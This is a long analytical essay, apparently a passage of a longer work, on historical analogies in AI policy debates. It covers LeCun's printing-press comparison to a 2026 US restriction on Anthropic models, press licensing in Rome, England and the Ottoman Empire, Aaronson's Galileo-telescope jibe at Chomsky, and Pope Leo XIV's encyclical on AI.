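Hornstein describes two opposite lessons that Americans drew from Vietnam. One was to stay out of such wars, and the other was to use overwhelming force from the start. She argues that both influenced President Obama, who sent more troops to Afghanistan to leave sooner. If people can use the same war to argue for both escalation and withdrawal, their conclusions must depend on something else, in this case their beliefs about why America lost.

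Both sides of a dispute can easily use the story of Galileo by picking the similarity that suits them. Some people who doubt that humans are warming the climate compare themselves to Galileo because most experts disagree with them. Their opponents can compare the doubters to Galileo's judges because the doubters refuse to accept the evidence.

To break the tie, a speaker has to name a critical property that only one side has. This property is often a relation between the two sides. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines analogy as a similarity in which the same relations hold between different things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. In 1633, the relation that mattered was that the cardinals could imprison Galileo for publishing and he had no such power over them.

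## Is restricting AI like banning the printing press?

On 12 June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two of the most capable AI models then available. Within a week Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, compared the order to a ban on the printing press. The history he relies on is partly wrong. The Church never banned printing, and historians have found no decree from the Ottoman sultans banning it. But the Church did license books, which is closer to what governments are now doing with AI, and licensing the press had harmful effects that should worry anyone who wants to license AI.

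### The order that LeCun was answering

Anthropic, an American AI company, had released both models on 9 June. They had the same underlying abilities, but Fable came with more safeguards and was open to the public, while Anthropic mostly limited Mythos to organisations it had vetted. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic it needed a licence to supply either model to anyone outside the United States, or to any foreigner inside it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official explained that another company claimed to have "jailbroken" Mythos, meaning it had got around the model's safeguards. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security.

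The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company cut off all its customers to make sure it complied. Martin (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* that the company disagreed with the reasons for the order. Anthropic said its tests had found only minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that the same standard would halt nearly every new model from every leading company. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June. According to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic had promised in return to look for security risks, work with officials on rules for future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said he could reimpose the restriction if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed.

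### LeCun's argument

LeCun had been making the comparison for at least two years. He argues that the printing press spread knowledge to ordinary people, which did far more good than harm, and that the authorities who restricted it were protecting their own power or the jobs of scribes. In his view, AI also spreads knowledge to ordinary people and critics exaggerate its dangers, so governments that restrict it will do the same kind of harm as the enemies of the press.

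He gave the fullest account of the benefits of printing in 2024, in a clip from the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Why the Ottoman empire banned the printing press*. Without it, he said, there would have been no Enlightenment and no American or French Revolution, and people would still live under feudal regimes. He admitted that printing also led to 200 years of religious conflict in Europe, but thought nobody today would call its overall effect negative.

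At VivaTech, a trade fair in Paris, LeCun applied the printing press comparison to the order against Anthropic. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). He also argued there that language models pass on knowledge rather than create it, and that people learned to deal with the spam and scams that email brought. At the United Nations, he said that fears about cyberattacks and recipes for biological weapons were "very widely overstated".

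LeCun was objecting to two different kinds of restriction, and a reader could oppose one without opposing the other. In Paris he attacked limits on who could use a closed model, one that runs only on its owner's computers. At the United Nations he mainly attacked proposals to ban open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he also accused Anthropic, which the June order hit, of "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal".

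### Howard's argument

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches machine learning, reached a similar conclusion from nearly the opposite starting point. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) answered the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, which proposed safety standards for the most capable models and suggested that governments might license their release and perhaps their development.

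Howard reasoned that a general-purpose AI model is like a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm. Regulators could make it safe only by keeping the full model away from the public and letting people use it through a restricted service. But employees of the licensed companies would still have the full model, and if AI became extremely powerful, they would have an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the governments regulating them. Others would then steal the models or spend what it took to build their own. Howard thought this would reverse the Enlightenment, when societies that had reserved education and power for a few began to trust ordinary people with both.

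Howard preferred to regulate how AI is used. A hospital that relied on AI would have to meet medical standards, anyone who connected AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and people who did harm with a model would be liable for it.

The two arguments do not combine well. LeCun opposes restrictions because he thinks AI is not very dangerous. Howard worried most that AI would become the most powerful technology in history. If it did not, he wrote, licensing would be a shame but "we can live with it". Evidence that AI is dangerous therefore weakens LeCun's argument, but it can strengthen Howard's, because it makes leaving the technology to a few companies riskier.

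### The popes and the press

The popes took up printing early. Bauer (2022), in *Margaret Meserve's 'Papal Bull' details how the Renaissance church used print*, writes that they first used it for indulgences, which brought in money, and for official decrees. In 1478 conspirators murdered Giuliano de' Medici, a member of Florence's ruling family, during Mass. Pope Sixtus IV had been in contact with some of them, and he and the Medici argued over the affair in printed pamphlets. Popes also used print to attract pilgrims to Rome.

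The Church soon tried to control printing. In 1479 Pope Sixtus IV praised the University of Cologne for checking irreligious books and gave it full powers of censorship. In 1487 Pope Innocent VIII made bishops everywhere responsible for censoring books. Catholic Online's *Censorship of Books* says this order went unheeded and only the archbishop of Cologne seems to have published it. Pope Alexander VI reissued it in 1501 for four German church provinces.

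The Fifth Lateran Council's *On printing books* set the general licensing rule in 1515. Pope Leo X wrote that printing had developed with God's help and had brought "many benefits", since people could now own many books at small expense. But he complained that some printers were selling books that contained errors against the faith or attacked prominent people. Both the local inquisitor and the bishop or his delegate now had to approve each book before printing, except in Rome, where two papal officials did this. The penalties for disobeying were public burning of the books, a fine of a hundred ducats towards St Peter's basilica, a year's ban from printing and excommunication. Examiners who charged for their approval or delayed it also risked excommunication.

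LeCun is right that fifteenth-century authorities tried to limit the use of the press, but wrong to treat this as hostility to printing itself. Howard quotes two policy analysts who make the opposite mistake. They list the printing press among technologies that caused a panic, and say policymakers at the time were unlikely to do much to restrict such technologies.

The comparison with AI is closer once the history is corrected. Leo X thought that printing was a valuable invention but that people could misuse it, so someone should check each book before it was published. People who want to license AI reason in much the same way. That reasoning can be good or bad depending on how serious the harm is (for Leo, the harm was heresy) and whether the examiner can recognise it, so the similarity doesn't make them wrong.

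Enforcement was uneven. Printers issued Protestant books in large editions and often reprinted them, so destroying one edition seldom destroyed the text. History of Information's *Pope Leo X Decrees the Most Stringent Papal Censorship Before the Reformation* quotes the historian Rudolf Hirsch, who thought that censorship slowed the spread of ideas in places but doubted that it ever wiped one out. But the mere survival of ideas is a low standard of success for the defenders of the press. Where the Church could enforce its rules, as in Italy, science suffered even though the ideas survived elsewhere.

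### Did the Ottomans ban printing?

LeCun's other example is the Ottoman Empire, which he said in 2024 had banned printing in Arabic script for 200 years. The first official Muslim press in Istanbul opened only in 1727, almost three centuries after Gutenberg began printing in Mainz, but it is doubtful that a ban caused the delay.

The historian Kathryn Schwartz investigated the supposed Ottoman ban on printing in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017). Her teacher Ann Blair retraces the search in a *contribution to the MEBB session in tribute to Kathryn Schwartz* (2023). Schwartz traced the claim through citations to André Thevet, a French priest who wrote in 1584 that Sultan Bayezid II had forbidden printed books on pain of death in 1483, and that his son Selim I had confirmed the order in 1515. Thevet gave no source, and nobody has found either decree. Schwartz found two later decrees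 about printing, but neither banned it. In 1588 Murad III ordered his officials to protect two Italian merchants who were importing printed books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish. In 1727 Ahmed III permitted the new press.

Thevet's story also fits badly with other events. In 1483 Bayezid received a printed geography book as a gift from Florence. Leber adds in *Dealing with Printing in Sixteenth-Century Constantinople* that Jews from Spain set up a press in Istanbul ten years later without asking for special permission. These facts are evidence against a ban on all printing, but much weaker evidence against LeCun's version, in which the ban covered only Arabic script.

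The evidence for a ban on printing in Arabic script is mixed. Nicolas de Nicolay, a French traveller, reported in the sixteenth century that Jewish printers in the empire "are not permitted to print the Turkie or Arabian tongue". But Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, an Italian count who had lived among Ottoman soldiers as a prisoner of war, denied that the Turks were under any prohibition. He wrote that they wanted to protect the living of the copyists, who numbered 90,000 in Istanbul when he was there. *Printing banned by Islam?* (Pearse, 2009) collects these texts and concludes that there was "plainly a ban in practical effect", whether or not a sultan ever issued one. Pearse is right that something stopped people from printing in Arabic script despite repeated offers from foreigners. Marsigli's explanation supports LeCun's point about scribes, but a trade resisting competition does not resemble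 the June order as a government ban would.

Leber suggests that there was too little demand, since imported books could satisfy the small elite who wanted printed works on geography or medicine. The press's record after 1727 seems to support this. It issued few books, and Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution* dates the real beginning of printing in Turkish and Arabic to the nineteenth century. If a ban had been the main obstacle, permission should have made more difference. However, Ahmed III's permission excluded theology, religious law and commentary on the Koran, and religious books were probably what most readers wanted.

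Three economists put the rulers' interests at the centre. In *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010), a sultan collects more tax if religious scholars persuade people that he deserves obedience. An example with invented numbers shows how this could lead him to restrict a useful technology:

| Policy | National output | Ruler's share | Ruler's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
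| No printing | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Printing without religious books | 110 | 38% | 41.8 |
| Unrestricted printing | 120 | 30% | 36 |

In this model, the country would be richest with unrestricted printing, but the ruler does best by allowing dictionaries and forbidding theology, which is roughly what Ahmed III did. The model also explains why the Ottomans adopted firearms quickly, since guns made the sultan stronger. Its weakness is that Coşgel and colleagues assumed the sultans had heavily restricted printing before 1727, and Schwartz later found no documents showing that they had.

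### What the press did for cities

LeCun's claim that printing did a great deal of good has better support. Dittmar, in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, compared European cities that had a press by 1500 with similar cities without one. Between 1500 and 1600, the cities with presses grew 60% faster. In a summary for VoxEU, he put their advantage at 21 percentage points of population growth, in a century when the average city grew by 30%.

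Printers might have chosen cities that were going to grow anyway, which would produce the same pattern. But Dittmar found that the cities with presses had not been growing faster beforehand. His result also held up when he used each city's distance from Mainz as a check. Printing spread outwards from Mainz, so a nearby city was more likely to get a press early for reasons that had little to do with its prospects.

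These figures compare cities with and without a press, not licensed and unlicensed printing, and both Catholic and Protestant authorities were controlling books in the century that Dittmar studied. His results are evidence against keeping AI away from people altogether, but they are little help in deciding whether a government should inspect the most capable models before release.

### What a model can do that a book cannot

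AI models, like printed books, give many people cheap access to what others know, which is the similarity LeCun emphasises. In his speech at the United Nations, which Belshaw transcribed, LeCun described language models as good at storing knowledge and repeating it at the right time, a description that would also fit a library with an excellent librarian. But he made an exception for coding and mathematics, where he said models could "invent new things a little bit". By the end of 2026 this greatly understated what models could do in those fields, and the exception matters because coding is the main skill a cyberattack requires.

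Some defenders of open models accept that AI differs from a book because it can act. In *When Gatekeepers Panic*, amdatalakehouse (2026) compares AI companies to the authorities who banned Diderot's *Encyclopédie* in 1759, yet concedes: "A book informs a reader who then acts. A model acts." Someone who buys a manual on breaking into computers still has to understand it, practise and carry out the attack. The same person can hand most of that work to an AI agent, a model connected to tools that let it run code and send messages. The agent can try to exploit a known flaw, read the error message, change its approach and move on to the next computer.

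Howard argued in 2023 that models are only mathematical functions, so developing one cannot be harmful and the law should deal with whoever uses it. This was easier to believe when most people used AI by chatting with it. Developers now test agents by letting them act, so a mistake can do damage before release. Punishing users also works best when the police can find them, which is difficult if an attacker abroad runs a downloaded model on his own machine.

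Recent evidence on cyberattacks partly supports those who want restrictions. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. A ban on open-weight models would not have stopped the illegal resale, but better security would have helped against attacks using either kind of model.

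The evidence on biology is more favourable to LeCun. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, some with help from AI models. This help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The trial could have missed a modest effect because of its size, and it did not test experts or the stronger models released since. Still, it is direct evidence against the idea that a chatbot can turn any beginner into a competent biologist.

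The difference between these two results makes sense. An agent can carry out a cyberattack entirely on computers, but a novice in a laboratory has to handle the samples, and the model can only advise him, much as a book would. The printing press is therefore a better comparison for biology than for hacking, at least while robots do little laboratory work. But the possible harm from biology is much greater and harder to repair than the harm from hacking.

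Printed books and open-weight models are also alike in that a publisher who discovers a problem cannot recall the copies already in circulation. LeCun's opponents can use this similarity, since it is the best reason to inspect a dangerous model before release rather than afterwards.

### The Stationers' Company

Unlike LeCun's examples, England's history supports Howard's argument. In 1557 Queen Mary chartered the Stationers' Company, a guild of London printers and booksellers. With few exceptions, only its members could print, and in return the company helped the Crown with censorship. It could search printers' premises and seize illegal books. A member who entered a title in its register gained the sole right to publish it.

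The arrangement lasted, with interruptions, for well over a century. A decree of 1637 limited the number of master printers in London to twenty, and the Licensing Act of 1662 restored that limit. By the 1690s the philosopher John Locke was complaining that the company's monopoly extended to ancient Roman authors, so English scholars had to pay high prices for poor editions when better ones were available from Holland. He passed his objections to friends in Parliament. In 1695 the House of Commons refused to renew the Act, and its published reasons mostly concerned monopoly, intrusive searches and delays to trade rather than freedom of thought. Printers set up in Bristol, Shrewsbury and Exeter within a few years.

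After press licensing ended, the government could still prosecute an author or printer for seditious libel or blasphemy once a work was published. Howard wants a similar arrangement for AI, in which people could build and share models freely but would be held responsible for harmful uses.

A similar monopoly could develop in AI without anyone planning it. In June, Anthropic promised, among other things, to report malicious activity to the government. A company can do this if its model runs on its own computers, but a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot see what strangers do with them. If the government required this promise before any model could be released, it would in effect forbid open-weight models. Anthropic also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week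 government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company hoped this could become the basis for "systematic rules for the whole industry". Large companies would then help write the rules that their smaller competitors had to follow.

Axios reports that David Sacks, the White House's chief AI adviser, also feared that the biggest laboratories would capture the regulator, so he kept mandatory licensing out of an executive order earlier in June. But the later June order is poor evidence of capture because it took a leading company's best models off the market, and the Crown did not usually treat the Stationers that way.

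Licensing can also send business abroad. After France banned the *Encyclopédie*, Swiss publishers brought out cheaper editions and sold many copies to French readers. Many capable open-weight models already come from China, so strict American rules might lead foreign customers to use those instead. In response to the June order, some European lawmakers called the American power to shut off access a "kill switch" and argued that Europe needed its own AI. LeCun was making a similar argument at the United Nations, and it does not depend on the printing press analogy. If most people get their information through a few AI systems, whoever controls those systems can influence what they read.

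### The reply from the safety side

Supporters of AI licensing can answer that they want to examine what a system can do, whereas censors examined what a book said. According to the white paper passages that Howard quotes, new abilities are hard to predict, and only intensive testing can reveal many of them. If a test shows that a model can break into a well-defended network, other testers can repeat it, but no such test could show whether a book endangered its readers' souls.

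Supporters of regulation can also point out that the white paper's proposal is much narrower than Leo X's decree, which covered every "book or other writing of whatever kind". The proposal would regulate only models that might have dangerous abilities, so most AI could remain as free as most books are now. Governments require approval for new medicines and airliners before sale, and few people call that medieval, although there too approval costs money and can favour large manufacturers.

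This is a good answer to LeCun, but it does not fully answer Howard. A narrow rule still leaves the most powerful models, the ones he was worried about, with the companies that can get licences. Supporters of licensing need to say who will watch the licensed companies, and how outside researchers will get enough access to test their claims.

They also need better procedures than the government used in June. Officials and Anthropic disagreed about whether the jailbreak was serious, and the company said afterwards that the industry had no consistent way to assess jailbreaks, as Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports. The official who defended the order could say only that it might end in a few weeks. Published tests, a firm deadline and a right of appeal would make it harder for a government to use safety as a pretext, and a regulator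 independent of the large companies would be less likely to protect them from competition.

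## Are AI sceptics like those who refused to look through Galileo's telescope?

While LeCun compared people who restrict AI to people who restricted books, other writers have compared people who doubt AI to Galileo's opponents. In March 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson likened the linguist Noam Chomsky's criticism of ChatGPT to Jesuit astronomers declining to look through Galileo's telescope. In May 2026 David Orban, a writer who argues for AI rights and human enhancement, warned that Pope Leo XIV was repeating the Church's mistake about Galileo. Aaronson was wrong to blame the Jesuit astronomers, though part of his complaint about Chomsky was fair. Orban's comparison is weaker, because observation alone cannot settle who counts as a person.

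### Chomsky's essay and Aaronson's reply

Chomsky wrote "The False Promise of ChatGPT" for *The New York Times* with the linguist Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull. They argued that a child works out a language's grammar from very little data, whereas a language model needs an enormous amount and could learn languages impossible for humans as easily as human ones. They thought such a model could describe and predict but never explain, because explaining requires understanding what could and could not be the case. They called these defects "ineradicable".

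One of their examples was the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to." English speakers understand that other people can't reason with John. Chomsky and his co-authors wrote that a language model might well take it to mean that John won't talk to anyone.

Aaronson, who was then on leave from his university to work at OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, pointed out on his blog that they had not checked. When he tried the sentence, ChatGPT handled it correctly. He wrote that Chomsky and his followers, like the Jesuits with the telescope, were really angry at reality for producing something they had not predicted.

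### Who refused to look

The men who reportedly refused to look through Galileo's telescope were university philosophers, not Jesuit astronomers. The best known is Cesare Cremonini, who taught Aristotle's philosophy at Padua. He was a good friend of Galileo's and, according to History Today's *Galileo's Telescopes*, the highest-paid academic in Italy. In 1611 a mutual friend told Galileo that Cremonini had said he did not want to approve of things he had not seen, and that looking through "those glasses" gave him a headache. If the headache was real, he must have tried the telescope at least briefly, though in most accounts he simply refuses.

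Cremonini was not defending the Bible. The Vatican Observatory describes him as an atheist who would not have cared what Scripture said about the heavens. The Inquisition was investigating him, and in May 1611 its cardinals asked whether Galileo's name appeared in the case.

Giulio Libri, who taught the same subject at Pisa, was an opponent of Galileo. When Libri died at the end of 1610, Galileo joked that Libri, who would not look at the new sights from the Earth, might see them on his way to heaven. In a letter to Kepler of 19 August 1610, Galileo complained that the leading philosophers at Padua would not look at the planets, the Moon or the telescope, although he had offered a thousand times.

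Later writers placed the refusal at Galileo's trial. In *Extraterrestrial* (2021), the Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb repeated a claim that Galileo's accusers would not look through his telescope, while defending his own theory that an object passing through the solar system was debris from an alien civilisation. The Vatican Observatory replied that refusing to look had nothing to do with the trial. Jesuits had confirmed Galileo's discoveries long before it, and one of them, Christoph Scheiner, had since published an extensive telescopic study of the Sun. National Catholic Register's *Everything Your Friends Know About Galileo Is Wrong* lists Loeb's book among several recent ones from respectable publishers that repeat such legends.

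### Why people doubted the telescope, and what convinced them

In the spring of 1610, a careful astronomer had good reason to wait before accepting Galileo's discoveries. Galileo announced them that March in *The Starry Messenger*, where he warned readers that they would need a telescope that magnified at least twenty times. Most telescopes then on sale were weak, and he did not tell readers what type of glass to use, the size and focal length of the lenses, or that he had put a ring over the front lens to block its badly shaped edge.

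Biagioli argues in *Replication or Monopoly* that Galileo did this deliberately. Galileo expected others to confirm his discoveries easily and worried that they would then make the next ones before he could. So he sent telescopes to princes and cardinals, who would not compete with him, and avoided giving any to mathematicians.

Even Kepler did not get a telescope from Galileo. He had supported Galileo in print but had not seen Jupiter's moons, because his twenty-power telescope gave a dim, blurred image and the best of his others magnified only about ten times. When he asked for a better instrument in August, Galileo replied that his best one was now in the Grand Duke of Tuscany's collection and that he had taken apart his lens-grinding machine to move house. In the same letter, Galileo mocked the philosophers of Padua for refusing to look through his telescope.

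People who did look were not always convinced. Galileo demonstrated the telescope in several cities, and some of his guests said they could not see what he described. They could look through the instrument but had little chance to examine it. In Bologna a sceptic named Martin Horky secretly made a cast of the front lens, probably while Galileo was asleep. Then, for about two months from late May, Jupiter was too close to the Sun for anyone to observe its moons.

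Other people settled the question by observing Jupiter's moons through good telescopes. Antonio Santini, a Venetian merchant with no background in astronomy, built one and saw the moons in May 1610. Kepler saw them around the end of August, using a telescope that Galileo had sent to the Elector of Cologne. Observers in England and France saw them in the autumn.

In Rome, the Jesuit mathematicians of the Roman College made some telescopes themselves and got others from Santini. They saw Jupiter's moons in late November, but their leading astronomer, Christoph Clavius, wrote that they were still not sure these were planets. They kept watching, and on 17 December he confirmed the discovery to Galileo, nine months after *The Starry Messenger* came out.

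This was good evidence because the observers used lenses from different makers. A flaw in Galileo's telescope might produce false points of light, but it would not make other people's telescopes show the same points moving around Jupiter from night to night. Galileo took the Jesuits' records seriously enough to copy them out. The Vatican Observatory found that a popular book had printed one of these copies as "Galileo's observations of Jupiter's moons", although he had labelled it as the Jesuits' work.

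The Jesuits were slower to comment in public. *I Am Now the Starry Messenger*, a study of their reaction, suggests that they waited more than a year because the telescope had not yet been shown to be reliable and because their order had strict rules. In 1611 Cardinal Bellarmine asked the Roman College whether the observations were true, and its astronomers agreed that they were. *Galileo and Bellarmine* adds that the college's philosophers and theologians were less pleased, because the discoveries counted against Aristotle. Aaronson therefore accused the astronomers, the one group of Jesuits who had looked through the telescope, of refusing to do so.

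Clavius did resist one of Galileo's conclusions. According to the Edward Worth Library's *Galileo and the Telescope*, by March 1611 he had accepted Jupiter's moons, the odd shape of Saturn and the phases of Venus, but he did not accept that the Moon's surface was uneven. He suspected that the Moon was smooth and looked patchy because some parts were denser than others. He was wrong, but he had seen the patches and disagreed about their cause. That April he attended a gathering in Rome where, according to the Vatican Observatory, he could look through Galileo's own, better telescope.

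### What remains of Aaronson's point

Aaronson could replace the Jesuits with Libri and keep much of his argument. Chomsky and his co-authors predicted that a language model might make a particular mistake, which they could have tested in a minute on a free website. They also wrote that "we know from the science of linguistics" that such programs have serious limits, which resembles relying on Aristotle to determine what the sky must contain.

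But they had looked at what ChatGPT produces. Watumull had asked it whether it would be moral to make Mars habitable, and the essay included its answers. Much of their argument was about what such answers show about the program that produces them. In that respect they were more like Clavius studying the Moon than like Libri.

Researchers have since tested their claim that language models learn possible and impossible languages equally well. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Julie Kallini and her colleagues trained small language models on ordinary English and on altered versions that no human community would speak, such as English with its words shuffled or with grammar that depended on counting words. The models learned ordinary English more easily. This is evidence against the claim, although the models were small and every altered language was based on English. Chomsky is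 still right that children need far less data, and he may be right that they learn in a very different way.

Chomsky's essay has aged much worse as a prediction of what AI could do. It conceded that language models might help with computer programming or suggest rhymes for light verse. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Aaronson reported that month in a blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The proofs concern the permanent, a quantity computed from a square table of numbers. They show that no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate it efficiently, because the number of steps grows too fast as the table gets larger. The question had been open since the late 1970s, and the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026), called the answer the year's most important result in computational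 complexity so far. The result concerns what could not be the case, which Chomsky and his co-authors thought these systems could not grasp.

Some doubt about AI was as reasonable in 2023 as doubt about the telescope had been in 1610. A company can choose its best examples, and a test's answers may be in a model's training data. When OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, it did not disclose the model's size or training data. Outsiders could use the model but not examine it, just as Galileo's guests in Bologna could use his telescope but not examine it. The 2026 proofs largely avoid this problem. Both came with versions written for Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, so readers can run the check without having to trust the company or know how its model works.

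So someone who still denies that AI can do original mathematics is much like Libri. The comparison doesn't fit someone who accepts that it can but doubts that it understands or feels anything. A proof is evidence of what a system can do, and people disagree about how much that tells us about whether it has experiences.

### What Leo XIV wrote

Leo XIV has made a claim of that second kind. On 15 May 2026 he signed *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), an encyclical, or formal letter of papal teaching, about AI. The date was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the conditions of workers. According to Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, the new encyclical deals with jobs, autonomous weapons and the power of a few technology companies. At its launch on 25 May, Leo said that the Church had no technical answers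 and did not want to replace those with expertise.

Most of the encyclical is about what people do with AI, but Leo also describes what AI is. In passages that Orban quotes in *Where the Pope is right about AI*, Leo writes that AI systems "merely imitate" intelligence, feel neither joy nor pain, and have no moral conscience. He also rejects transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of human nature, and writes that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed".

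Popes do not usually launch encyclicals in person, but Leo did, beside a member of the industry he was criticising. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the audience, "We need informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing." According to Saveriani's *Magnifica Humanitas*, Olah also said that researchers find evidence of introspection in AI models, and internal states that function like joy, satisfaction, fear, pain and unease. He said he did not know what this meant but thought it deserved continued attention.

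Olah's findings don't directly contradict Leo, since a state can function like pain without anyone feeling it. But they make it harder to treat the question as closed, and Leo's willingness to share a platform with Olah suggests he wasn't trying to avoid the evidence. The theologian Anna Rowlands, who also spoke at the launch, writes that some people welcomed Anthropic's presence as serious engagement, while others thought the Vatican was naive and risked being captured by a company.

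Cusack (2026), in *Reactions to Magnifica Humanitas reveal anxieties of the AI age*, collects responses to the encyclical. *The New York Times* found it "disappointingly mild", whereas *Forbes* emphasised its warnings of moral and social collapse. The blogger Matt Yglesias complained of Leo's "superstitious mind/body dualism", though he thought Leo raised good points about the risks of AI. Cusack answers that the whole encyclical depends on the belief Yglesias dislikes, that a human being is more than an information processor. This describes the encyclical fairly, but it doesn't show that the belief is true.

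### Is it a second Galileo case?

Orban and Leo both reject the idea that people must earn their worth, and both worry about AI monopolies. Orban also proposes a right to live with dignity without enhancing oneself. But he expects AI systems to become a new kind of person, and he thinks the limits of human nature are accidents that we may overcome. He writes that the Church took 500 years to admit its error about Galileo, and hopes it will not take as long to admit its error about transhumanism.

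John Paul II's speech in 1992 came 359 years after Galileo was sentenced in 1633, not 500, and Rome had let Catholics publish books on the Earth's motion since 1822. The mistake weakens Orban's argument only slightly, since 359 years is still a very long delay. None of the passages he quotes from Leo mentions Galileo, so the comparison appears to be his own. But Rowlands, who was at the launch, admits that the Vatican has a "chequered history" of theological reflection on science and medicine.

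The more serious problem with the comparison is that Galileo and the Church disagreed about a fact. They disputed whether the Earth moves, and Bradley and Bessel eventually found effects of its motion in starlight. Leo's statement that humanity must never be surpassed is about what people ought to do. If engineers built something that surpassed humans in every way, they would show that it was possible, but Leo could still say they should not have built it.

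Personhood involves both factual and moral questions. Whether an AI system feels pain is a question of fact, though there is no agreed way to test this. The moral question is whether feeling pain, reasoning or making plans should entitle something to a person's rights. Two people could agree on every measurement of a machine and still disagree about its rights, just as people who agree about the biology of animals disagree about whether to eat them.

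The factual part of Orban's argument is stronger. Leo writes that "no computational system, however sophisticated, can create a heart that gives itself". If he means that no machine will ever have feelings, the words "however sophisticated" rule out any future evidence. Bellarmine was more careful in 1615, when he allowed that theologians would have to reinterpret Scripture if someone demonstrated that the Earth moves. But Leo may mean only that a machine cannot love as a creature with a soul does, and it is hard to say what evidence could count for or against that.

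Orban also leaves out cases in which the Church opposed a fashionable idea about improving humanity and was right. In 1930 Pope Pius XI condemned compulsory sterilisation on eugenic grounds, when many American states practised it and many biologists supported eugenics. Orban wants enhancement to be voluntary, which is an important difference, but eugenics was also a plan to change human beings. It is therefore closer to transhumanism than astronomy is, and it suggests that popes' objections to such plans deserve a hearing.

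### Did Copernicus demote humanity?

People who make Orban's kind of argument often add that doubts about AI come from wounded pride. On this view, Copernicus removed us from the centre of the universe, people resented it, and AI is now removing us from another privileged position.

Sigmund Freud gave the best-known version in 1917, when he wrote that science had dealt three blows to humanity's love of itself. Copernicus showed that the Earth is not the centre of the universe, Darwin showed that humans descend from animals, and Freud's psychoanalysis showed that the conscious self is not master in its own house. He thought people resisted psychoanalysis partly because it hurt their pride. This explanation was convenient for Freud because he could treat his critics' objections as evidence that he was right.

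Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who writes about the ethics of AI, added a fourth blow in *The Fourth Revolution* (2014). He argued that Alan Turing's work on computing had ended our unique position as processors of information, because machines now handle many tasks that once required human thought. He thinks machines can often do better than us without understanding anything, so his argument does not depend on their being conscious or even intelligent.

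Dennis Danielson, a literary scholar who has studied Copernicus's reception, shows that the first blow in this series is largely a myth. In Aristotle's universe, the centre was the bottom, where heavy and corruptible matter sank, and the perfect heavens were far above. Dante put hell inside the Earth, with Satan at the exact centre of the universe. In the sixteenth century, the essayist Michel de Montaigne described humans as living in the filth of the world, on the lowest floor of the house and farthest from the heavens.

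Early supporters of Copernicus thought he had raised the Earth's status. In *The Starry Messenger* Galileo promised to prove that the Earth moved and outshone the Moon, and that it was not the place where the universe's dirt collected. Kepler thought humans could study the heavens better from a moving planet, as a surveyor measures a distant object by looking at it from more than one place. The English Copernican John Wilkins reported in 1640 that some opponents considered the Earth too vile to be among the planets and thought it belonged at the centre because that was the worst place.

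Danielson finds the idea that Copernicus demoted the Earth in French writers of the later seventeenth century, including Bernard de Fontenelle, who praised Copernicus for reducing human vanity. By then astronomers had put the splendid Sun at the centre, so the centre looked like a place of honour, and readers forgot that it had not been one when the Earth was there.

Copernicus's theory could still unsettle people. If the Earth was one planet among several, the others might have inhabitants, and theologians had to ask whether Christ had died for them as well. Many medieval Christians also believed that God had made the heavens for human benefit, even if humans lived at the bottom. Danielson's evidence shows that losing the centre did not hurt people's pride, though the new astronomy may have hurt it in other ways.

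Floridi's claim about computers may be stronger than the precedent he gives for it. Medieval scholars boasted of being able to reason, not of living at the centre of the universe. Following Aristotle, they defined humans as rational animals and thought reason set humans above the beasts. A machine that proves theorems therefore challenges something people were proud of.

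## Would an AI trained on the books of 1633 have sided against Galileo?

An AI trained on the books of 1633 would probably have doubted Galileo, and so might a careful human reader of the same books. In *Theory Is All You Need*, the management scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg (2024) use this imaginary AI to argue that language models cannot originate knowledge. That conclusion is now too strong, because AI has since overturned assumptions that most experts held, though mainly in mathematics, where a proof can show that the experts were wrong.

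Felin and Holweg imagine a language model trained in 1633 on everything published up to then. Works by Aristotle and Ptolemy, and textbooks such as Sacrobosco's, would greatly outnumber those of Copernicus. A model's answers reflect how often words occur together in its training texts, so Felin and Holweg think this one would describe Galileo's belief as "delusional and in no way grounded in science". It would be more likely to endorse Tycho Brahe's astrology, which was popular with educated readers. In their view, a model produces true statements only because people happened to write them more often than the alternatives.

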